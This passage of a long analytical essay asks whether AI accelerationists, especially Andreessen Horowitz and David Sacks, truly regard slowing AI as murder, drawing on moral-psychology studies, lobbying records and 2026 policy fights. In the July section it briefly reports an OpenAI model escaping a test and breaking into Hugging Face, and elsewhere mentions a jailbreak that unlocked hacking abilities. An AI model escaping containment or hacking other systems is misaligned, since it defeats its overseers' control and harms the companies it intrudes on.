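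Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, tested the effect of moral language directly, using topics close to AI policy. In three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans, they gave people arguments against crime-surveillance technology or against algorithms that help companies choose whom to hire. Some people read that the technology was harmful, unfair or a threat to liberty, while others read that it was expensive and inefficient. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but the moral arguments made them see the issue more as a question of right and wrong, and the practical ones made them see it less that way.

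In the third experiment, the researchers also measured willingness to compromise, partly with a game in which people could earn money. Moral arguments reduced that willingness. The effects in this research were probably small, since the researchers planned the third experiment to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, based on the results of the second. All the participants read arguments against a technology, so we don't know whether arguments in favour of one would work the same way.

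If they do, the word "murder" could make accelerationists less willing to bargain, even if Andreessen chose it only for effect. His readers may come to hold the prohibition on slowing AI more sincerely than he does. Supporters of a pause would also be making a mistake if they responded by calling AI companies murderers. An argument about the harm an accident could cause might persuade as many people and leave them more willing to accept a deal.

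The two sides may still have some common ground. An Italian study, *Omission and Compromise*, suggests that people on the left, in the centre and on the right may be equally unwilling to trade away values that protect individuals, such as avoiding harm and treating people fairly. Accelerationists who worry about dying patients and campaigners who worry about extinction both want to protect people from harm, but disagree mainly about which danger is greater.

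### How to test an accelerationist

A researcher could adapt these designs to people who display the e/acc label, with other technology workers as a comparison group. The researcher should first ask participants to suppose that the danger from AI is real. Otherwise, a refusal to pause AI might show only that they don't believe in the danger.

She could then vary the amounts, as Baron and Leshner did. Would they delay a medical AI by one day if that would certainly prevent an accident that would kill a million people? Would they delay it by a year to prevent a one in ten chance of the same accident? Someone who says yes to the first question doesn't hold the absolute version of the murder claim, even if they say no to the second. If they say no to both, they might be following an absolute rule, and she could then ask whether they would also forbid an AI company from causing a death through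 haste.

A version of Tetlock's story would help show what accelerationists hold sacred. Suppose an official spends weeks considering a six-month pause in AI development that might prevent a catastrophe, then decides against it. If accelerationists are weighing lives, they should think better of her for taking the decision seriously. If they condemn her for considering the pause at all, acceleration is probably sacred to them.

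Finally, the researcher could offer one group a pause alone, a second group a pause with a large payment to AI startups, and a third group a pause with a public admission by its supporters that patients may die waiting. If the payment makes people angrier and the admission makes them calmer, they are reacting as the absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza did. If the payment persuades them to accept the pause, their objection was negotiable.

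No one has run such an experiment on accelerationists, so studies of other groups offer only rough guidance. Accelerationists who see AI as a moral issue will probably compromise less than those who don't, because researchers have found this pattern on many different issues. But we can't use the share of settlers who ruled out giving up land to estimate the share of accelerationists who would rule out a pause, because settlers might lose their homes in a peace deal, while most followers of e/acc would lose some time or money in a pause. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, gives a similar warning about two brain studies of people willing to fight and die for sacred values, because the researchers had chosen participants for their extreme views.

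A representative sample of the movement would also be hard to find, because its members often use pseudonyms and adopted its name partly as a joke. The most vocal members might be the easiest to recruit and the least typical.

Baron and Leshner also warn that their results don't predict behaviour, and that negotiators are almost expected to exaggerate at the start. An investor lobbying against a bill may get a better deal by pretending that his position is absolute, while someone answering an anonymous questionnaire gains little by doing so.

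## What accelerationist investors have lobbied for and accepted

Lobbying often reveals more than a manifesto about what is negotiable, because lobbyists have to tell legislators which laws their employers could accept. The best-documented accelerationist lobbying comes from Andreessen Horowitz, also called a16z, the venture capital firm that Andreessen runs with Ben Horowitz. In December 2023, two months after the manifesto, Horowitz announced that the firm would support candidates who were optimistic about technology and oppose those who wanted to choke it off.

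### Little Tech and the endorsement of Trump

In their July 2024 agenda for "Little Tech", their name for startups, Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians who favour startups, oppose those who don't, and work "in good faith" with anyone who is sympathetic but has concerns. They said a politician's party and other opinions would make no difference. The offer to people with concerns suggests that their firm expected to compromise on some things.

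Less than two weeks later the two founders endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, lists their three main reasons as taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. President Biden's Treasury had proposed a 25 per cent tax on the unrealised gains of people worth more than $100 million. Andreessen called the proposal "the final straw" and said it would force founders to keep selling shares in their own companies and would end venture capital.

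On AI, they objected to an executive order Biden signed in October 2023. It mainly required developers of the largest models to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of safety tests. Andreessen thought it would lead to an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few big companies. He also said White House officials had told him they could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had done with nuclear physics.

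If Andreessen literally believed that slowing AI was mass murder, it is odd that a tax proposal was the deciding factor. But he said the tax came "on top of everything else", and he may have thought that destroying startups was another way of slowing AI.

*VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026), a post on the technology blog Techdirt, reprints another part of the conversation. Horowitz recalled Trump telling them over dinner that AI was "very scary" but that America had to beat China to it. Horowitz agreed, and added, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." He compared regulating AI in advance to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour.

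Horowitz therefore accepts regulation only after something has started to go wrong. That is sensible for cars, because the first uncontrollable one would kill a few people and legislators could then set a speed limit, but it would be a terrible policy for a technology that might kill millions the first time it failed. Horowitz evidently doesn't think AI is like that, since he told listeners that nobody had built anything on the way to a sentient model.

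Trump won and revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Masnick thinks the founders cared more about access than policy, since they complained at length that Biden wouldn't meet them and enjoyed a three-hour dinner with Trump. He also points out that the founders kept quiet when Trump's administration restricted new models in June 2026. But lobbyists usually want access to influence policy, so the complaints about meetings are weak evidence for his view on their own.

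### The fight over SB 1047

The firm's biggest fight of 2024 was over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and required at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to test them for catastrophic risks, write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut the models down. The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1.

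Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Garry Tan's Y Combinator each published an open letter against the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener accused both of making "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". In its 2 August reply letter, a16z (2024) made seven main objections to the bill and disclosed that it managed investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI.

Some of the firm's objections were good. Executives would have had to describe their model's dangers under penalty of perjury, although nobody could reliably measure them. The firm predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the documents useless. It also pointed out that startups can't afford the "armies of lawyers" that large companies employ.

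Other objections were weaker. The firm called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless because many startups had raised more than that from investors, but a startup that raises $150 million doesn't necessarily spend $100 million of it training a single model. The firm also warned that at least three models already exceeded another of the bill's thresholds, 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, but the firm had counted the operations used in the models' original training.

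The firm's seven objections were about startups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and open-source models. None was about patients who would die waiting for a cure. A lobbyist might leave out that argument because legislators would find it far-fetched, so the omission is only weak evidence that the firm didn't believe it.

Later in August the legislature removed the criminal penalties and exempted fine-tuning projects that cost less than $10 million. These changes addressed two of Andreessen Horowitz's complaints. But NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), written with other opponents, argued that the bill's basic fault was regulating how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them, and that no amendment could fix this. Andreessen Horowitz had made the same argument. It objected that American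 software companies had always been free to research and build whatever they liked until they offered it to the public, and that SB 1047 would end that freedom. On this point, the firm could offer Wiener only its support for a different kind of law.

The bill's supporters thought the campaign against it was dishonest as well as fierce. *Lies and deception*, on Garrison Lovely's Substack, attacks a letter organised by Y Combinator, in which founders claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". That was untrue, because the charge would be perjury, which requires a person to lie knowingly. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged in its own letter that perjury has to be wilful, but thought the threat of prosecution would frighten developers anyway.

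Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Andreessen thanked him for siding with "freedom to compute", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). But Newsom's own reasons were quite different. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered large models doing harmless things and ignored small models that might be dangerous. He also wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, which is nearly the opposite of what Horowitz had proposed two months earlier. A year later, Newsom signed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and transparency reports.

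### The campaign to override state laws

In *Who Regulates AI?*, a16z counted more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 and complained that many would regulate how developers build models. The firm wanted preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws.

The main argument from a16z was that state laws burden small companies. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* says that a startup with a handful of engineers has to take some of them off its product whenever another state passes a law. Large companies can bear this more easily. The argument is fair for laws that cover startups, but much less persuasive for laws that apply only to companies training the largest models.

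Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, came closer to the manifesto in an interview for Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). "If you focus on model development, you literally slow the process of developing models," he said. But he worried that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones, and he didn't mention deaths. He also denied that the firm opposed all regulation, and said it supported laws to protect consumers.

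In 2025 a16z sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan. It proposed that the federal government lead regulation of the AI market and that states police harmful conduct within their borders. The firm was offering to accept federal rules if the states gave up their power over how companies build models.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Andreessen supported it. The bill would have preempted state laws without requiring AI companies to meet a federal safety standard in return. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on enforcement from the bill. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to a defence bill later that year and failed again.

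Much of the opposition came from Republicans. According to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*, nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a South Carolina Republican's letter against curbing state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said he would go ahead with his state's own protections.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to curb state AI laws, which Congress had refused to do through legislation. At the signing he called for "a central source of approval" for AI rules, Justin Hendrix reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, according to The Contrarian's *The Great AI Sellout*, a hostile account. A president can't repeal a state law, so the federal government would have to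 win these cases in court.

In early 2026 the administration also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill that would have required AI companies to be more transparent. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Fiefia campaigned against the AI industry's money and won his race for the state Senate in June.

### What the firm offered Congress

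*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* is Andreessen Horowitz's fullest statement of what it would accept. The firm published the nine-part roadmap in the same month as Trump's order.

| Subject | What the firm proposed | Likely effect on the speed of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses | Apply existing criminal, civil rights, consumer and competition law to AI, and fill any gaps | Little or none |
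| Children | Require parental consent for under-13s, and parental controls, warnings and suicide protocols for teenagers | None, though companies would have to change some products |
| National security | Have a federal office test what AI can do in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks | None, unless the office could block a release |
| Transparency | Make developers of powerful models publish a short list of facts | A few hours' work for each model |
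| Federal and state roles | Let Congress govern how developers build models, and let states police how people use them | Faster, if state laws would have caused delays |
| Workers and education | Pay for training, apprenticeships and AI lessons in schools | Slightly faster, if at all |
| Infrastructure | Provide computing power, data and more energy | Faster |
| Research | Fund basic and high-risk AI research | Faster |
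| Government services | Make federal agencies plan how they will use AI | Slightly faster, if at all |

The firm bases its transparency proposal on food nutrition labels. Developers would publish who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the kinds of input it takes, the languages it supports, and its licence terms. These facts are useful to customers, but none would help anyone judge whether the model is dangerous. California already required much more of the largest developers.

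The proposal on national security is more surprising. Andreessen had dismissed the fear that AI would turn on people as a "category error", but his firm, presumably to reassure legislators, suggested that a government office might test for "the ability to evade human control". Still, the firm wanted policy to depend on what such tests find, so in principle the results could justify a restriction. This fits with Andreessen telling Thompson in 2023 that he would change his mind if an AI did something devious of its own accord.

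In the same part of the roadmap, the firm claims that AI adds no new risk in cyberwarfare because it helps attackers and defenders alike. This is a poor argument, because AI might help one side more than the other. Even equal help could be dangerous, just as giving everyone in a town a gun could lead to more shootings even though it also arms the victims.

Of the measures the firm accepts, only liability might slow a frontier developer. The firm would leave people free to sue in state courts, and a company that fears a large negligence award may test a model for longer before releasing it. But the firm also wants judges to consider whether a company took good-faith precautions, and in 2024 it fought the extra liability in SB 1047.

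Nothing in the roadmap would let an official stop a training run, limit its size or hold back a finished model. The firm was willing to negotiate about children, fraud, testing and labels, and it made some concessions that could cost it money. For example, the rules on children would affect Character.AI, a companion chatbot popular with teenagers, in which the firm had led an investment. But it made no comparable offer on the pace of frontier development, which is what the accusation of murder is about.

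The firm's lobbyists behaved as if they expected a deal. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment*, Collin McCune, who leads its work with government, described "real conversations" with congressional committees about what a package of AI laws might contain. A proposal to Congress is also a starting point for negotiation. If the firm was privately ready to accept, for example, a 30-day safety test in exchange for preemption, announcing this in advance would have been foolish.

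### Leading the Future

In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single national standard. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, also backed it. By April 2026 the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

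A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit connected to it, according to WYSU (2026). Each network supports candidates from both parties.

Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had also promised to regulate AI, and in his victory speech he told the AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

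Concern that Bores's law would cause deaths does not easily explain the attack on him, because writing a safety plan and reporting accidents would hardly delay a cure for cancer. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have caused longer delays, so Leading the Future had some reason to see him as a threat to speed. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg he thought the network was warning other politicians that it would attack them too if they regulated AI without consulting the industry. If so, the network wanted to be consulted and probably expected to reach an agreement.

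The network didn't try to persuade voters that slowing AI kills people. In Texas it spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement referred to investing in technology to defeat China but didn't explicitly mention AI. Gober won his primary.

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, according to an article posted by the Office of Representative Lieu. That record is less impressive than it sounds. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns the candidates' gratitude and improves the PACs' success rate. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, also mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super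 PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The network did badly in close races. In South Carolina, its Republican arm and a group that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million on the Senate candidate Darline Graham, by Sataua's count. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money at nearly $4.1 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Republicans the network had supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost, though Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it backed in Florida, kept his seat.

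Some of these candidates would have lost anyway, because 2026 was a good year for Democrats. But the industry had noticed before anyone voted that it was unpopular. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. It had helped to defeat one legislator who had written an AI law, but its side had not won the national standard it wanted, and many of the politicians it would have to persuade had just seen its spending fail.

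Innovation Council Action did even less. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched the advocacy group in March 2026 and said it would spend $100 million promoting Trump's AI agenda. David Sacks publicly welcomed it. The White House had reportedly been annoyed that Leading the Future also supported Democrats. Almost three months later, Transformer reported in *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* that it could find no election spending by the group and that the group's YouTube video had 15 views. The group doesn't have to name its donors, and it may have spent money in ways that leave no public record. Sacks's endorsement shows that he wanted Trump's policy to succeed, but it doesn't show that he thinks slowing AI is murder.

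### Commercial interest and sincere belief

Commercial interest explains most of this record. A firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies would want few rules on development, one national set of rules instead of fifty state ones, and public money for computing power. It could easily accept laws against fraud, which would interfere with few of its companies' plans. The founders' $50 million is also less of a sacrifice than it seems. It equals about 0.14% of the $35 billion that investors had committed to the firm by 2024, so a slightly better return on the firm's AI investments could repay it.

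Martin Casado, a partner who led the firm's campaign against SB 1047, said afterwards, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). He thought academics and technologists should lead the debate in future. He also granted that making AI developers liable for harm might be worth doing, though it would break with decades of software policy, which suggests that he didn't consider such regulation absolutely forbidden.

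Yet Andreessen has said things that a purely commercial lobbyist would probably avoid, because they make it harder to win over a cautious senator. Hays (2024) reports in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* that Andreessen called regulation of AI "the foundation of a new totalitarianism" and wrote that restricting AI means restricting mathematics. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that the brain is just mathematics too. Andreessen also made the same case about nuclear power, where he seems to believe American regulators have done enormous harm.

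Both explanations can be true. A doctor who is paid for each operation may sincerely believe that her patients need more of them, and the pay may be part of the reason she believes it. To separate belief from interest, we would need a case where they conflict, such as a rule that slowed the firm's competitors but spared its own companies. SB 1047 came fairly close, since its thresholds were meant to exclude small startups, and the firm opposed it anyway. But the firm also predicted in its letter that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, and mentioned that several of its own companies had raised well over $100 million to train their models, so its opposition fits either explanation.

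The record also covers only one firm and its allies. Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles have never lobbied a senator, and many have no AI investments to protect. Some may hold the murder claim more sincerely than Andreessen's lobbyists do, and others may have dropped it long ago. We can't infer either from what the firm has accepted, because its staff write proposals to win votes in Congress and have to offer legislators something in return.

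The founders of e/acc might object to the firm's central demand. In their *Notes* they warned against central control and imagined an archipelago of communities that compete under different rules. Fifty states with fifty AI laws are much closer to that than a single standard from Washington, and Trump's "central source of approval" sounds like something they started the movement to prevent. An accelerationist can still support preemption on the grounds that it removes more rules than it creates, but he would be putting speed ahead of the variety that the founders say makes fast progress possible.

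## How accelerationists responded when slowdowns were imposed or proposed in 2026

Until 2026, accelerationists mostly argued about slowdowns that nobody had tried. That year the US government planned to test frontier models before release, took two off the market and limited a third. More than a thousand people who build AI also asked for a way to slow it down. Anyone who literally believed that slowing AI is murder should have objected to each of these, whoever was responsible, and talked about the people who would die.

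### May: telephone calls to the president

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Officials became more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave only about 50 organisations access to it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the White House then revived the idea of government review of powerful models before release, which its officials had mocked under Biden.

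Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May setting up voluntary testing, under which companies could give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that executives were already travelling to the ceremony when Trump postponed it. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March but still attended briefings on the order, had reportedly said at them that he wouldn't oppose it. He then telephoned Trump to argue against it, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models.

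Sacks told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licence and slow releases, according to a Politico story that Kahn cites. He also worried that a later administration could easily make the tests compulsory. Trump told reporters he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Neither man is reported to have mentioned deaths when giving his reasons. Sacks could have told Trump that, if faster frontier AI would prevent 1 per cent of the world's deaths, a 90-day delay would lead to about 150,000 more deaths. He may have said something like this in a private call that went unreported. But the order might have caused a delay much shorter than 90 days, because officials could have tested a model while its maker was still finishing its own tests.

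Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and two other officials revived the order within two weeks, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and Trump signed it on 2 June. It set up voluntary testing and gave the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Sacks praised it because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

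He may have been making the best of a defeat, but his praise is consistent with his telling Trump in May that he feared a licensing requirement and could accept tests if the order ruled one out. He could not have accepted the tests so cheerfully if he thought any delay was murder.

### June: the government takes a model away

In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It scored 53.3 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45.7 per cent for the company's Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same model without strict safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

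On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic didn't know which of its customers were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

This was closer to dragging away a net than any pause in training would be, because Fable was a finished product that belonged to Anthropic and that people were already using. It wasn't a medical system, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so its absence probably led to few deaths, if any. But anyone who followed a rule against slowing AI should still have been outraged.

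Sacks defended the order the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave Fable's users the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

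Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs a computer security firm and had seen the report on the jailbreak, said the information would be more useful to defenders than to attackers. She called the order "a complete overreaction", according to Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*.

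Even if Sacks was right about the jailbreak, he was defending a government's decision to withdraw a working AI because it was dangerous. Andreessen's manifesto makes no exception for dangerous AI. Sacks didn't write the manifesto, so he wasn't breaking his own rule, but his reaction is good evidence that a prominent opponent of AI regulation can weigh speed against safety.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the libertarian R Street Institute, did object. The institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* quotes him as not wanting "politically unfavored actors" to have to pull models off the market late on a Friday to satisfy people in the administration. He had reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon in a dispute about the use of its models in autonomous weapons. His complaint was about arbitrary power and would have applied equally to a ban on a product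 unrelated to AI.

Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Meanwhile, the government let about 100 named American companies and agencies use Anthropic's latest models again, according to Evans (2026). In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the new controls "hugely bearish" for investors.

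This time Sacks objected. He wrote on X that Trump had been right a year earlier to say that America was in a global AI race and should win it by being "pro-innovation". "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", he added.

Sacks had defended one restriction and criticised the next within about two weeks. One explanation is that the order against Fable responded to a particular flaw and would end when Anthropic fixed it, whereas the request to OpenAI suggested that every new model would need the government's permission. A less flattering explanation is that Sacks dislikes Anthropic and objected less when it was the only company restricted. His posts are consistent with both explanations, and neither involves a belief that officials were killing people.

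Dean Ball, who had written Trump's original AI policy, made the same complaint about permission in more detail. He argued that the supposedly voluntary order of 2 June had created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the officials running it. He expected those officials to refuse every request to release a powerful model until they had a standard for what was safe.

Another argument was that the controls would make AI more dangerous. mtslive pointed out in *6/25* that developers learn about a model's faults from its users. If they kept their best models private just as AI began to improve itself, they would have little real-world data to guide them. And if one very powerful AI went wrong, there would be fewer safe ones to help people defend themselves. An accelerationist who makes this argument accepts that AI could be catastrophic but disagrees with supporters of the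 controls about how to prevent it.

### Whether the investors kept quiet

Mike Masnick of Techdirt accused venture capitalists of hypocrisy, recalling that Andreessen had said Biden's approach to AI would impose "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists". On 15 June he wrote that some of Trump's Silicon Valley supporters were defending the Fable order while others were conspicuously quiet. Two weeks later, in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, he wrote that he could find no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted supporting Trump.

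Masnick somewhat understates how demanding Biden's policy was. He calls it voluntary, which is true of the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let a government institute test their models, but the reporting rules in Biden's executive order were compulsory. Even so, Biden never forced a company to withdraw a model, so anyone who considered his policy tyrannical should have thought Trump's was worse.

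The charge of silence is too broad. Sacks first defended the controls and then criticised their expansion. Andreessen wasn't literally silent either. In mid-June he posted a long satire that exaggerated the cases against and for AI regulation. In the first, regulators stifle startups in garages and would once have banned horse-drawn carriages. In the second, regulation brings order, safety and a vast new compliance industry. According to Coinlive, he drew no single conclusion. He posted again in late June, and readers interpreted that post in opposite ways.

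Andreessen clearly condemned Biden's policy. He could have condemned Trump's controls just as clearly, but chose not to. Masnick is therefore right about the contrast, at least in Andreessen's case, but wrong to call Andreessen's response to Trump's controls silence.

Andreessen may have objected in private. By that summer he was one of Trump's advisers on science and technology, and Sacks had just shown how much a phone call could achieve. An adviser who attacks the president in public may lose the chance to change his mind. A sensible lobbyist would therefore object privately, and so might someone who thinks delay is harmful but believes he can shorten it by staying on good terms with the people in charge.

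Staying silent while publishing jokes about both sides of the question is harder to reconcile with a belief that slowing AI is murder. People do sometimes stay silent about killings in order to stop them, as diplomats may when they negotiate for hostages, but they don't usually publish jokes about the matter at the same time.

Jason Calacanis, a technology investor, was blunter in an interview that Masnick quotes. Asked why investors had been so angry with Biden, he answered, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." He said that business people prefer an administration that lets them help shape its policy, even if they have to humiliate themselves for the access. Calacanis stressed that he was describing other people's views, and he doesn't speak for Andreessen. If he is right, these investors object less to controls than to having no say in them.

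Verdon also did not condemn the administration when he blamed Anthropic in July for its own troubles. He fears domination by a single company, so he may not have minded the government restraining Anthropic. But the government was gaining the kind of control over AI that he started a movement to prevent.

### July: a request for brakes

In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a letter asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

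*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

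These tools might include ways to check that a rival laboratory has really slowed down. Developing them wouldn't delay any cures, so the murder charge gives no immediate reason to oppose the letter. An accelerationist might still oppose it because governments that have tools to slow AI will probably use them. That objection would need a separate argument that governments would use them badly.

The letter's critics made several arguments of this kind. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects many of them:

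- Steven Sinofsky mocked the signatories for asking the government to stop work that they could stop doing themselves.
- Thierer said it was outrageous for the two leading American laboratories to ask the government to push for global limits on the whole industry, and he feared a global gatekeeper that would weaken America without restraining China.
- Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down.
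- An entrepreneur who posts as Suhail wanted the government to regulate a laboratory that ships an unsafe model and leave the rest of the industry alone.

Sinofsky's criticism is weaker than it sounds. A fisherman can consistently ask for limits on everyone's catch while he keeps fishing, because the fish will disappear even if he alone stops. But the people who run the laboratories could at least have proposed terms on which they would slow down. Catalini's question is harder to answer. The signatories wanted an international effort because they knew an American slowdown might not be enough, but they had no guarantee that China would join.

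None of the critics on the Brief's list accused the signatories of killing anyone, and the list doesn't include Andreessen, Verdon, Sacks or Huang. The clearest reference to saving lives came from a signatory. Vie McCoy, an OpenAI employee, told "my accelerationist followers" that "I stand with you on the side of eliminating death and disease", and promised to fight any attempt to pause forever. The blogger thezvi quotes the post in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, among other signatories' statements. McCoy evidently expected these followers to care about the people AI might save, and thought someone could share their concern and still want a way to slow AI down.

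According to one count in the same post, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Some of the others may have been afraid to sign or may never have seen it, so we can't count them all as opponents.

### How slow is slow?

Ball had joined OpenAI by July, and he signed the letter a month after attacking the government's controls. He said he wanted a plan in case a slowdown became necessary. In thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he says that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

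This is possible because they expect an enormous acceleration. Samuel Hammond, another supporter of pacing, predicts that once AI does all the work of AI research, an improvement that now takes three to six months could happen at least every 24 hours. If governments slowed that pace tenfold, each improvement would take ten days, and AI would still progress about 9 to 18 times faster than it does now.

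Hammond's forecast may be wildly wrong. But if it is right, patients would get new treatments much sooner under pacing than they expect today, though later than they might have without it. By the manifesto's standard, anyone who died during that delay would still be a murder victim, because pacing would be slower than the fastest possible course. It would be odd to call someone a murderer for speeding up AI progress tenfold when a larger speedup was possible.

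Many opponents of the letter also don't want AI progress as fast as Hammond describes. They want good chatbots, better medicine and new scientific discoveries, and they expect these to arrive over years. As thezvi points out, their idea of fast progress is slower than many signatories' idea of slow progress. The two sides could agree on how quickly AI should improve and still quarrel because they disagree about how quickly it will improve.

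### August and September: who may slow down whom

Jensen Huang of Nvidia had published his own letter on 24 July supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. He argued that they give American developers and cyber defenders more tools, and persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) says that Huang and Zuckerberg both fear that concentrated control would weaken America and empower a few gatekeepers. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so Huang's policy would make any later slowdown harder to enforce. It would probably also help Nvidia sell more chips.

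Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Sacks compared this to a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using fear to obtain rules that would favour Anthropic. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) argues that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Americans have bought hundreds of millions of cars, for example, despite having to deal with the DMV.

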